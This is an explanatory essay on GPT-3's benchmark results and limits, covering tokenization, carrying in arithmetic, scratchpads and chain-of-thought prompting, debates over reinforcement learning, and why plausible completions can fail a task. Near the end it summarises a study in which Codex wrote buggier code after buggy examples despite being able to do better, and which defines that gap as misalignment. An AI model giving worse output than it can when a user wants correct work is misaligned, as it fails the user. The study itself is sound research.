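Benchmarks report the average, multiplied by 100.

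### Recalling facts and choosing endings

GPT-3 answered TriviaQA questions using only its weights. With one example in the prompt, it matched the previous record, which was set by a system that searched an index of 21 million documents before answering. With 64 examples, it beat that record. With no examples, it scored 64.3%, compared with 60.5% for the best fine-tuned system that also answered without searching.

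GPT-3 did less well on two similar quizzes. On Natural Questions, it scored 29.9%, against 36.6% for the same memory-only system. On WebQuestions, its score rose from 14.4% with no examples to 41.5% with 64. A few dozen unrelated examples can't have supplied the missing facts, so much of the initial shortfall probably came from the style of the questions and answers. Brown and colleagues suspected this too, and thought that Natural Questions might also require finer detail from Wikipedia than GPT-3 had absorbed. TriviaQA is more lenient. For a question about the painter Marcel Duchamp, it accepts more than a dozen answers, including his pseudonym "r mutt".

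Choosing how a text should continue is close to what GPT-3 was trained to do, and it did this well. On StoryCloze, where the task is to choose the right last sentence of a five-sentence story, it scored 87.7%, against 91.8% for the best fine-tuned system. It also correctly answered 65.2% of a set of old analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The average applicant scored 57%, and guessing would give 20%. HellaSwag was harder because its makers had selected wrong endings that fool language models. GPT-3 scored 79.3% there, compared with 85.6% for the best fine-tuned system and 95.6% for people.

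GPT-3's good results on recall did not extend to school science. It got 70.1% on the easier half of the ARC exam questions and 51.5% on the harder half, more than 20 points behind the best system on both. Giving it worked examples hardly improved its scores.

### Translation in two directions

GPT-3's training text was 93% English by word count, which helped it translate into English. With 64 examples in the prompt, it translated from French, German and Romanian about as well as the best systems trained for translation that Brown and colleagues could find. They warned that they did not know the translation literature well and that better French and German systems probably existed. The Romanian comparison is more reliable. GPT-3 scored 39.5 BLEU, and a specialised system trained on 608,000 labelled examples scored 39.9.

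GPT-3 was far behind when translating out of English, with 21.0 BLEU from English into Romanian against 38.5. Brown and colleagues thought this might be partly because it used the tokens of GPT-2, whose training text was almost entirely English. So in 2020 a developer could reasonably have used GPT-3 to draft English versions of foreign customers' messages, but would have needed another system to translate the replies.

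### Comparing two passages

On the SuperGLUE benchmark, Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with BERT-Large, an older model about one five-hundredth of its size. BERT-Large averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples, while GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. GPT-3's advantage was that it needed almost no labelled data. A company with plenty of labelled data could get similar results from a model small enough to run in-house, and the best fine-tuned system scored 17 points higher than GPT-3.

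The scores behind the average range from 92.0% on COPA to 49.4% on WiC, where guessing gives 50%. The WiC task is to judge whether a word is used in the same way in two sentences. In one question, an outfitter equips a safari in the first sentence and a man buys boots from an outfitter in the second. The official answer is "no", which is debatable. Brown and colleagues tried several wordings of the task without success. When the prompt had no examples, the seven smaller models scored 0%. Guessing would get about half of the questions right, so those models can't have been giving answers in the expected form.

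In ANLI, the model reads two pieces of text and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. The questions were collected in three rounds, with the aim of finding ones that defeated the best models of the time. GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds. The last score is too high to be luck. It covers almost half the distance from guessing to the score of the best fine-tuned system, which got only about half of that round's questions right.

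Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two sentences or snippets. Its results on SAT analogies complicate this, because those questions also require comparing two pairs of words. But a correct analogy can be written as one sentence, and GPT-3 can assign that sentence a probability. In WiC and ANLI, the model has to read both texts and then give the result of the comparison in a single word, such as "yes" or "neither", which may be harder for a text predictor.

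GPT-3 had mixed results on reading tests. On CoQA, it scored within three points of people. On QuAC, which also consists of conversations about a passage, it scored 13 points below an early baseline system. CoQA accepts answers in free wording, while QuAC requires specific stretches of the passage, so GPT-3 could evidently follow a passage but had trouble with some forms of answer. It also did badly on DROP, which requires counting or arithmetic on facts in the passage (36.5 F1 against 89.1).

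### Was one-directional reading to blame?

GPT-3 reads from left to right. When it processes a word in the first of two sentences, it has not yet reached the second, and it can't revise its representation of the first sentence afterwards. Later tokens can still draw on earlier ones, so GPT-3 can compare the sentences, but only while processing the later tokens. BERT and its relatives are bidirectional, so they can interpret each word using the words on both sides. Brown and colleagues conjectured that this difference might explain GPT-3's poor results on WiC, ANLI, QuAC and RACE, all of which involve looking back over a text and then giving a short answer.

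Other one-directional models provide a test. *Scaling Language Models* and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* report RACE-h scores for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and *Would I Lie To You?* lists scores for two more.

| Model | Setting | RACE-h |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Fine-tuned on RACE | 57.4% |
| GPT-3 | Few-shot | 46.8% |
| MT-NLG | Few-shot | 47.9% |
| Gopher | Few-shot | 71.6% |
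| Chinchilla | Few-shot | 82.3% |
| LLaMA 7B | Zero-shot | 46.9% |

In *Would I Lie To You?* (2024), a fine-tuned GPT-1 scores more than ten points higher than GPT-3, although its 117 million parameters are less than a thousandth of GPT-3's. Reading in one direction therefore doesn't limit a model to 47%. Chinchilla came within eight points of the fine-tuned record without any fine-tuning. However, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the scores of Gopher and Chinchilla are not comparable with those of GPT-3 and MT-NLG, because the prompts had different formats. MT-NLG has 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and scored only one point higher, so the format may account for much of the difference between the two pairs of models.

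The fine-tuned record may overstate how well those systems read. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) points out that the highest-scoring systems were very small by comparison (one had 223 million parameters) and might have been exploiting statistical regularities in the questions instead of reading better.

In *GPT Understands, Too* (2021), Liu, Zheng and colleagues replaced the worded prompt with a string of numbers that training could adjust. GPT-style models had trailed BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE after ordinary fine-tuning, but with this method they did about as well, and sometimes better. Some users later used other prompts to get GPT-3 itself well above chance on WiC.

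ANLI has remained difficult. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six base models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, on its third round. The bigger models far outscored a fine-tuned BERT, but none exceeded 70%, and all did poorly without examples. Some answers marked wrong on such tests may not be errors. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of the largest model's answers that were marked wrong on a similar benchmark, and found every question at least somewhat ambiguous.

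Reading only from left to right can still reduce a model's accuracy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* by sending seven commercial models each prompt twice in a row, so that the second copy could draw on the whole of the first. Accuracy improved significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and never got significantly worse. The largest gains came on tasks designed to show the effect. When one small model had to find the 25th name in a list of 50, with the question placed after the list, its accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. The benefit mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, perhaps because they often begin by restating the question.

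*PARTREP* (2026) proposes refining this workaround by repeating only the most important tokens, since a full second copy doubles the length of the input. The extra length would have mattered with GPT-3's small context window. All this suggests that one-directional reading was a handicap for GPT-3 but a poor explanation for its chance-level scores. Its training and the way the questions were put to it probably mattered more.

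### Test questions in the training text

A high test score means less if the answers were in the model's training text. Before training, OpenAI searched that text for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a test. Where it found a match, it cut out those words and a window of 200 characters around them, and it discarded any document that these cuts split into more than ten pieces. The bug mentioned earlier made this filter fail on long documents such as books.

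Brown and colleagues therefore measured the effect of this overlap after training. They flagged every test question that shared a run of words with the training text (8 to 13 words for most benchmarks) and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. If it had memorised answers, its score should be lower on the unflagged questions.

| Benchmark | All questions | Unflagged questions only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71.2% | 71.3% |
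| RACE-h | 46.8% | 46.7% |
| PIQA | 82.3% | 79.3% |
| Winograd | 88.6% | 86.2% |
| German to English | 43.0 BLEU | 40.8 BLEU |

In a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half of the questions were flagged for overlap with the training text, but removing them barely changed most scores. Many of the matches were harmless. Over 90% of the questions in QuAC and DROP were flagged because their source passages came from the web, but in every case the researchers inspected, the training text contained only the passage, without the questions and answers. The flagged German sentences also appeared without their translations.

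Brown and colleagues put asterisks on two sets of results. One was for Winograd, the pronoun test, because 132 of its 273 problems were in the training text, though in a different format. The other was for PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks. GPT-3 beat the fine-tuned record of 79.4% on PIQA, but only about equalled it on the questions that weren't flagged as possibly appearing in the training text. That comparison may be unfair to GPT-3, because a model one twenty-fifth of its size, with much less capacity to memorise, had about the same drop in score when the flagged questions were removed. This suggests that the flagged questions were simply easier, though Brown and colleagues could not prove it.

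The search for matching words also misses reworded questions, and the questions it doesn't flag may be easier or harder than the ones it does. But memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the overall pattern of results. TriviaQA tests recall of facts the model has read.

### Stories, parodies and small programs

The benchmarks did not measure much of what impressed GPT-3's first users, who posted poems, dialogues, literary parodies and satire. To sample its verse, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 two poems by other writers, followed by the title "Shadows on the Way" and the name of the poet Wallace Stevens. After trying a few prompts, they printed the next four results without selecting among them. All four are recognisable as poems with a consistent mood, though the researchers had to cut some off where GPT-3 began another title or a prose commentary.

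Most published samples had been through more selection than that. Dale (2020), in *GPT-3*, a column on the language-technology industry, complained that many of the impressive outputs were the best of several attempts. His main example was a *Guardian* essay that the newspaper presented as the work of a robot. The editors had assembled it from the best parts of eight essays that GPT-3 produced.

One prolific early user, cited by Dale, estimated that he had read 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems for each one he kept. With GPT-3, once he had a good prompt, he kept about one in five, or even one in three. These figures reflect one person's taste and a lot of work on the prompts. But his GPT-2 had been fine-tuned on poetry and davinci had not, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

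The ratio also shows why GPT-3 suited some uses better than others. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is one in five, a writer has a 67% chance of getting something worth keeping in five attempts, and an 89% chance in ten. If *p* is one in a hundred, the chance in five attempts is only 5%. Even at one in five, a program that sends its first result straight to a customer would fail four times out of five. Dale therefore saw no problem with using GPT-3 for fiction and poetry, or for writing aids whose users could reject a suggestion, but advised against it wherever the truth of the output mattered.

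Warmerdam (2020), in *GPT-3*, a blog post for the chatbot software company Rasa, tested whether GPT-3 could generate the sample messages that Rasa's customers need to train their chatbots, given a few examples. The results were varied and grammatical, but small changes in the prompt's wording affected them. After "I want to order a pizza", GPT-3 wrote requests that suited an ordering service. After "Give me a pizza", it wrote requests for a table by the window. Its film rental requests were for DVDs. When Warmerdam asked for more messages of the same kind, it moved on to cash machines and travel insurance. He concluded that a person had to choose which messages to keep.

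GPT-3 could also correct clumsy English, although in one example that Brown and colleagues printed, it dropped "cheap" from a sentence about renting a house cheaply. Readers could hardly tell its short news articles from real ones, but its longer passages were repetitive, lost coherence and sometimes contradicted themselves. Its rhymes and puns were weak for reasons related to its tokenization, which also affected arithmetic and letter puzzles.

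The small programs surprised people most, because OpenAI had not set out to build a programming tool. Given a one-line description of a web page, such as five buttons with random colours and numbers, GPT-3 could write code that often worked or needed only minor repairs. Users also got it to turn plain English into database queries and search patterns. Nobody recorded how many attempts failed, so its success rate is unknown.

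## Limits set by tokens, memory and one pass of computation

GPT-3 could write a passable poem about almost any object but could hardly ever spell the object's name backwards. Failures like this came more from how the model worked than from its training data. It received text in chunks called tokens, used the same amount of computation on each one, could process at most 2,048 at once, and could not revise its output.

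### Letters inside tokens

GPT-3 receives each token as a number that identifies its entry in a list of 50,257. The number for a word contains no information about its letters, so the model can learn spelling only indirectly, for example from texts that spell words out. A capital letter or a preceding space can also change where a longer word is split into tokens. Two words that differ by one letter may share no tokens.

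The puzzles with inserted symbols and reversed words were two of five that Brown and colleagues made from 10,000 common words.

| Puzzle | Example | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Unscramble all but the first two and last two letters | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
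| Undo a rotation of the letters | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Unscramble all but the first and last letters | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Reverse the letters | stcejbo → objects | 0.09% | 0.48% | 0.44% |

The inserted symbols probably made the first puzzle easier. They split the word into single letters, which have their own tokens and are already in the right order. The reversed word "stcejbo" breaks into fragments with no regular relation to the tokens of "objects". But scrambled words also break into odd fragments, and GPT-3 solved up to 40% of those, so tokens can't be the whole explanation. An anagram with its end letters in place leaves few candidate words, and the model may have been guessing among them, a shortcut that isn't available for reversed words.

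Users tested the effect of tokens by changing the spacing in prompts. When they put spaces between the letters of anagrams, each letter got its own token and GPT-3 solved noticeably more of them. Acrostics, poems whose first letters spell a word, also started to work when the prompt listed the relevant letters separately. Rhyme did not improve in the same way. GPT-3 could explain rhyme and tried to use it, but outside familiar pairs its words often didn't sound alike, even when users added phonetic spellings. A prompt probably can't replace the knowledge of sounds that the model didn't acquire in training.

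Numbers were also split irregularly. The token list has a single token for "70710", while most other five-digit numbers break into two or more pieces of varying length. Before it can add two numbers, the model has to work out which digits in each piece are tens and which are hundreds. Commas limit the pieces to three digits. One user ran thousands of sums and found that writing the numbers with commas raised accuracy several-fold, and that dollar signs raised it a little more. Commas and dollar signs are also common in accounts, where sums tend to be right, so part of the gain may have come from imitating more accurate documents.

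OpenAI still had a good reason to use tokens. Text split into single characters can be about three times as long, so the context window would have held only about a third as much text.

### Addition in one pass

For each kind of sum, Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random problems and counted only exact answers. GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

| Length of numbers | Addition | Subtraction |
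|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 digits | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 digits | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| 5 digits | 9–10% | 9–10% |

GPT-3 also got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right, and 21.3% of problems such as 9 × (7 + 5). The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right, and under 10% of every other type of arithmetic problem.

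GPT-3's accuracy fell far more steeply from three digits to five than it would have if its mistakes in each column were independent. In that case, its 80.2% at three digits would correspond to about 93% per column, and it would have scored about 69% at five digits.

Carrying is one likely reason. Adding 54,321 to 45,678 gives 99,999, while adding 54,322 gives 100,000. A change of one in the last column alters every digit of the answer. At school, children deal with this by working from right to left. If *a* and *b* are the digits in column *i*, counted from the right, and *c* is the carry into that column, the next carry is

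$$c_{i+1}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i+b_i+c_i\ge 10\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each carry depends on the one before it, which makes the calculation serial. GPT-3 writes from left to right, so it must compute every carry before it writes the first digits of the answer. It has one pass through its 96 layers to do this, however long the numbers are.

GPT-3's 96 layers may be enough for five carries, and carries can also be computed in parallel. Learning such a method from examples is harder. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned Google models of up to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits. The models that had to give the answer directly never mastered the task, and they failed completely on sums of nine or ten digits.

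GPT-3 appears to have calculated most sums rather than recalled them from the web. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit addition problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17 of the 2,000. GPT-3 got about 1,600 right, so these matches could explain only about 1% of its correct answers. For subtraction, where it scored higher, they found 2 matches. Many of its wrong answers were also what a person gets by forgetting to carry a one, such as 622 instead of 632 for 347 + 285, which suggests that it was not looking up memorised sums.

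The search would have missed sums set out in columns or tables, and Brown and colleagues reported its results only for three-digit problems. There are fewer than 10,000 pairs of two-digit numbers, so memory could account for much of the perfect score on two-digit sums. There are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, so real but unreliable calculation is the better explanation for the three-digit results.

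### Drift and bad draws

In long stories, early events dropped out of the short context window. The text-adventure game AI Dungeon sent the model only about the last 1,000 tokens of play. If a player found a sword early on and the recent text didn't mention it, the model had no information about the sword. To work around this, users proposed having GPT-3 write an outline first and then expand each line in a separate call, with the outline in every prompt.

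Long texts could also drift while they still fitted in the window, though only after a while. Brown and colleagues had GPT-3 write 12 world news articles averaging about 500 words and asked around 80 people whether a human or a machine had written each one. The participants were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 88% for articles by a deliberately bad model. But the test measured only whether people could tell who wrote the articles, and an article can pass as human while being wrong or slightly muddled.

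Sampling can also draw a bad token, and the model then continues from it as it would from the user's own words. If each token has a 1% chance of being a serious mistake, a 200-token answer has a 13% chance of containing none. An early mistake can do more damage than a late one. If the answer to a word problem begins with "27" when the right answer is 9, the most natural continuation is an explanation of why it is 27.

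A low temperature reduced this risk, but in longer pieces it could make GPT-3 repeat a phrase over and over. Another option was the "best_of" setting, which compared finished completions and so could discard one that had become improbable after an early mistake. For hard questions with one right answer, users recommended a high temperature and up to 20 candidates. But "best_of" often made poetry worse, because the most probable poem tends to be repetitive or already famous. One user who wanted new versions of "Jabberwocky" got chunks of the original at every setting.

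### Writing out the steps

In 2020, users noticed that when GPT-3 failed a problem posed as a plain question, it could sometimes solve it in a dialogue. They wrote a scene in which a character worked through a sum aloud, or asked the character to guess an answer and check it. The model then had to produce only one small step at a time.

Writing out intermediate steps works because, within a single pass, each layer of a transformer can use only the results of earlier layers. The final result can return to the first layer only as a written token. When the model writes "carry 1", the next pass starts with that carry already worked out.

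Nye and colleagues turned this into a method they called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, the model writes something like this before its answer:

```
2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0
2 + 5 , 6 C: 1
, 8 6 C: 0
0 8 6
```

"C" is the carry. The second line adds 9 and 7, writes 6 and carries 1, and the third adds 2, 5 and the carry. Each line requires adding only one column, so a longer sum takes more lines, but each line is no harder. The spaces give every digit its own token, which avoids the irregular splitting. With scratchpads, the larger of the fine-tuned models learned to add, and they could partly generalize to longer numbers than they had trained on.

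Scratchpads also helped without fine-tuning. Given four examples, a Google model with 137 billion parameters evaluated 20.1% of polynomials correctly with a scratchpad and 8.8% without one. On short artificial Python programs, a scratchpad raised its accuracy at predicting the result from 11% to 26.5%, but only after Nye and colleagues relaxed the marking, because the model kept writing the wrong variable name on the last line. Under the original rule, it would have scored about zero with a scratchpad. On real programs, after fine-tuning on only 374 tasks, the model scored 5% with a scratchpad and 10% when it answered directly.

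In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) replaced the formal layout with ordinary sentences. Their prompts contained eight problems, each followed by a short worked solution and the answer. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It didn't help models with fewer than roughly 100 billion parameters, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

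They also tested what made the difference. Having the model write a row of dots before the answer, as long as the equation it needed, worked no better than having it answer directly. The dots give the model more tokens to process, but they don't carry intermediate results back to the first layer. Putting the explanation after the answer didn't help either, as expected if the answer can use only what comes before it.

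The models that Wei and colleagues called GPT-3 were text-davinci-002 and other instruction-trained models. The best evidence on the raw model is in an appendix to *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). The paper showed that starting the answer with "Let's think step by step" often worked without any examples. A second request then included the model's reasoning and ended with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that the model would state a number. It credited Reynolds and McDonell with an earlier prompt that asked the model to split a problem into steps, though they had not measured its effect.

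These are the scores on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take more than one calculation:

| Prompt | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3% | 8.0% | 17.7% |
| Eight examples, answers only | 8.1% | 14.0% | 33.7% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0% | 47.8% | 78.7% |
| Eight examples with written steps | 44.3% | 36.8% | 93.0% |

The paper's best-known result, a rise from 17.7% to 78.7%, therefore did not come from raw GPT-3. Still, davinci's own score rose from 3.3% to 44.3% when it was given examples, with no change to its weights. Anyone who tested it only with plain questions would have concluded that it could hardly do such problems. The raw 6.7-billion-parameter model reached only 6.3% with the same examples.

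Davinci did much worse than text-davinci-001 when given only the sentence, but better when given worked examples. This fits davinci's training as a text predictor, which rewards continuing a pattern. Even with the examples, it got more than half of these problems wrong.

Written steps can also go wrong. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and has 4 left after a ride. Asked how much he spent on the ride, text-davinci-002 correctly reached 81 dollars, but then subtracted that from the price of all 13 tickets and answered 36. Kojima and colleagues found that unnecessary steps after a correct result were typical of their method.

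Combining several attempts can reduce such errors. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. One attempt is usually wrong, but the most common answer among 40 attempts will almost always be right. Kojima and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with the raw 540-billion-parameter PaLM model. It scored 12.5% with plain questions, 43.0% with "Let's think step by step", and 70.1% with a majority vote over 40 attempts. Voting requires answers short enough to compare, and it makes a wrong answer more likely when the model's most common answer is wrong.

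### How much reasoning a base model already has

These results raised the question of how much of the reasoning in later models was already present before their extra training. Many of those models learned by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which favours answers that a program finds correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right.

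The trained models were better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. An invented case with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, chance per attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Problem B, chance per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average score, 1 attempt | 11% | 45% |
| Average score, 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

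After training, the model is much more reliable on A but no longer solves B at all. In one real comparison, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

A model can also reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning. Among the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution. They also found, in a check of only two problems, that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that the training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions did add new ones.

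For a developer, a right answer somewhere among 256 is useful only if something can pick it out. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get better answers from base models with no checker and no training. They favoured whole answers that the model considered probable, which is different from lowering the temperature. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. Opening *a* has one continuation, and the complete answer has a probability of 0.4. Opening *b* has three, each giving a complete answer with a probability of 0.2, so *b* has 0.6 in total. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the openings, while Karan and Du's method, at the same strength, squares those of the complete answers:

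$$\text{Low temperature:}\quad a:\ 0.4^2=0.16,\qquad b:\ (0.2+0.2+0.2)^2=0.36$$

$$\text{Whole answers:}\quad a:\ 0.4^2=0.16,\qquad b:\ 0.2^2+0.2^2+0.2^2=0.12$$

Low-temperature sampling chooses *b* 69% of the time, although *a* leads to the most probable answer. The other method chooses *a* 57% of the time.

Calculating this for every possible answer would take far too long, so their program approximates it. It writes a block of text, picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything from there, and tends to keep the new version if the model finds it more probable. This gives the sampler a way to take back a bad draw. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored as follows:

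| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% |

Lowering the temperature alone achieved more than three-quarters of the method's gain, and the rest required nearly nine times as many tokens. On a programming test, the method scored 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for the model trained with reinforcement learning, but that model had trained only on mathematics.

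Later work helps explain why rewriting is worthwhile. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the favoured answers differ from ordinary ones mainly at a few clustered points where the model is very uncertain about the next token. Only a few of the sampled tokens determine the rest of the solution, so Guo and colleagues concentrate the rewriting at those uncertain points.

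Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds anything new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable during training, while other problems stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems can fall even when the model learns to solve new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves small steps the model can already do, until it can combine them into solutions it could not reach before. This is plausible because a chain of ten steps, each right 40% of the time, succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts, but at 90% per step it succeeds about one time in three. Whether that is a new ability or a more reliable old one depends partly on how "new" is defined.

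By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed which answers a model gives but not how it internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved but suggests that training mostly sharpens what a base model can already do and may add new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

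All of these experiments used much newer models than GPT-3, some trained heavily on mathematics, so they can't show how much davinci could have done. A developer in 2020 could have tried something like Karan and Du's method, since the API returned log-probabilities and could continue a text from any point. It would have been expensive, and davinci's probabilities may have been a poorer guide to correct reasoning than the newer models'.

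### Which limits come from prediction itself

OpenAI chose GPT-3's tokens and window size. A different text predictor could read single characters or have a much longer window. The fixed computation per token comes from the transformer design. Nye and colleagues mention earlier networks that could use more computation on harder inputs, and such networks can also be trained on prediction.

Another limit would remain in any model trained only to predict human writing. People often publish an answer without the working behind it. A model trained on such text has to predict the answer immediately, however many steps it took the writer. It can write the steps out if a prompt makes them the likely continuation, but its training doesn't teach it to do so whenever a problem is hard.

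Bad draws also happen partly because the model predicts human mistakes. Sampling one token at a time from the model's probabilities produces each complete text with the probability the model assigns to it. If people make mistakes in 5% of their sums, a perfect predictor of their writing should make mistakes in 5% of its sums too. Low temperature, voting and Karan and Du's method avoid some of these errors by favouring the most common or most probable answers. But when most writers get something wrong, these methods make the model repeat the error more consistently.

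## Why a plausible completion can fail the task

GPT-3 estimates what text would come next, while a developer wants text that meets a standard. A translation has to be accurate, a program has to run, and an answer has to be true. The training loss measured none of these. The two aims agree only when the prompt makes a successful text the likely one. If *S* is the set of completions that meet the developer's standard, the chance of success on one draw is

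$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{c\in S}P(c\mid\text{prompt})$$

Better training brings these probabilities closer to what people would write. But as with the sums, even a perfect predictor would succeed only as often as those people do.

### How a perfect predictor repeats a myth

Suppose 70% of the people who write about some health question repeat a myth and 30% give the true answer. A perfect predictor gives the myth a probability of 70%. How often a user sees it then depends on the temperature:

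| Temperature | Answers that repeat the myth |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0 | 100% |

A developer who wants reliable facts would naturally set the temperature to zero, and would get the myth every time.

Changing the prompt can help more. Suppose the 70% comes from two kinds of page: forum posts, which repeat the myth 85% of the time, and medical reference works, which repeat it 10% of the time. If the prompt looks 80% likely to come from a forum post, the chance of the myth is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70. If the developer rewrites the prompt so that it looks 90% likely to come from a reference work, the chance falls to 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.175. At a temperature of zero, the answer is then true every time, with no change to the model's weights.

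### Articles that fooled readers

Before testing 500-word news articles, Brown and colleagues ran a larger test with shorter ones. They took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com and had models of several sizes write articles for them, averaging 200 words. A program selected and formatted the results so that nobody could pick out the best ones. For each model, about 80 Americans saw every headline with either the real article or the model's, and judged whether a person or a machine had written the article.

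| Writer of the machine articles | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% |
| 13 billion | 55% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 52% |

With the margin of error, the result for GPT-3 is between 49% and 54%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. These figures leave out "I don't know" answers, which were about 8% of all answers for GPT-3. By this measure, GPT-3 had almost fully achieved what it was trained to do.

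The GPT-3 article that fooled the most readers contradicted itself and got a fact wrong. Only 12% of judgements about it were correct. According to its subtitle, which came from the real story, Methodists opposed to gay marriage would form their own denomination. The article first describes the new denomination as conservative, but two sentences later the people leaving to form it are opponents of a stricter ban on gay clergy. It also describes a split in 1968, when two churches actually merged to form the United Methodist Church. Brown and colleagues noted that factual errors could give a machine's article away, because the model had no access to the events behind the headline. But readers can only notice such errors if they know the facts or check them.

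### Continuing the wrong kind of document

A bare question is as ambiguous as the news opening that GPT-3 took for a tweet. "What is the boiling point of ethanol?" could open an encyclopedia entry, but it could also be the first line of a worksheet, where the next line is most likely another question. Continuing with more chemistry questions would be a reasonable prediction, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted the answer. OpenAI's standard question-answering prompt dealt with this by starting with several trivia questions and their answers.

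The model's own mistakes can also change the genre partway through. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* reports the observations of Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who spent a lot of time with GPT-3. In a story set in Victorian times, GPT-3 might have a character take out a mobile phone. It could not go back and delete the phone, as a person who noticed the mistake would, and a published story with a phone in Victorian London usually has a reason for it. So the characters would start remarking on the inconsistency and wondering whether they were in a dream or a simulation.

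Another example comes from GPT-3's tendency to repeat sentences. Some of its training text discussed GPT-2, which had the same tendency, and quoted examples of the repetition. So after repeating a sentence several times, GPT-3 sometimes added a remark that this was an example of text from a language model. The remark was true, but it didn't help a user who wanted the rest of the essay.

### Matching the errors in a prompt

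Careless spelling in a prompt could make GPT-3's output worse, and careless code might do the same. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested this on OpenAI's Codex models, which had learned from public code but were still text predictors. The researchers used 158 problems from the HumanEval programming test and wrote solutions with subtle bugs for 30 of them. These programs ran but gave wrong answers, for example by counting one item too few. Before each new problem, the researchers placed three problems with correct solutions, three with faulty ones, or none.

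Codex wrote worse programs when the prompt contained faulty solutions than when it contained correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs, but this helped only a little.

The problems to be solved were the same in each condition, so the results with correct examples show that Codex could do better than it did after the buggy ones. Chen and colleagues used this to separate misalignment from incompetence. By their definition, a model is misaligned if it produces B when the user wants A, although it can produce A and can tell when the user wants it. Codex's score after correct examples supports the claim that it could produce A. To claim that it could also tell what the user wanted, they assumed, without trying it, that a little fine-tuning would teach it to recognise the instruction. They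 thought it unlikely that buggy prompts confused the model by being unfamiliar, since public code is full of such bugs.

A bug in the unfinished program does far more damage. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four other code models, with between 350 million and 6 billion parameters, on completing a program from its first part.

| Start of the program | Problems solved on the first attempt |
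|---|---|
| Correct partial code | 41.1–54.9% |
| Partial code with a potential bug | 0.5–3.1% |
| No partial code | 3.9–9.3% |

A programmer with a bug in the first half of a program would have done better to delete that half and let the model start from scratch. Imitation explains only part of this result. Sometimes the models did not react to the bug and wrote the same completion as they had for the correct code. In other cases the completion changed but still failed, perhaps because good code rarely leaves a bug in place and works around it.

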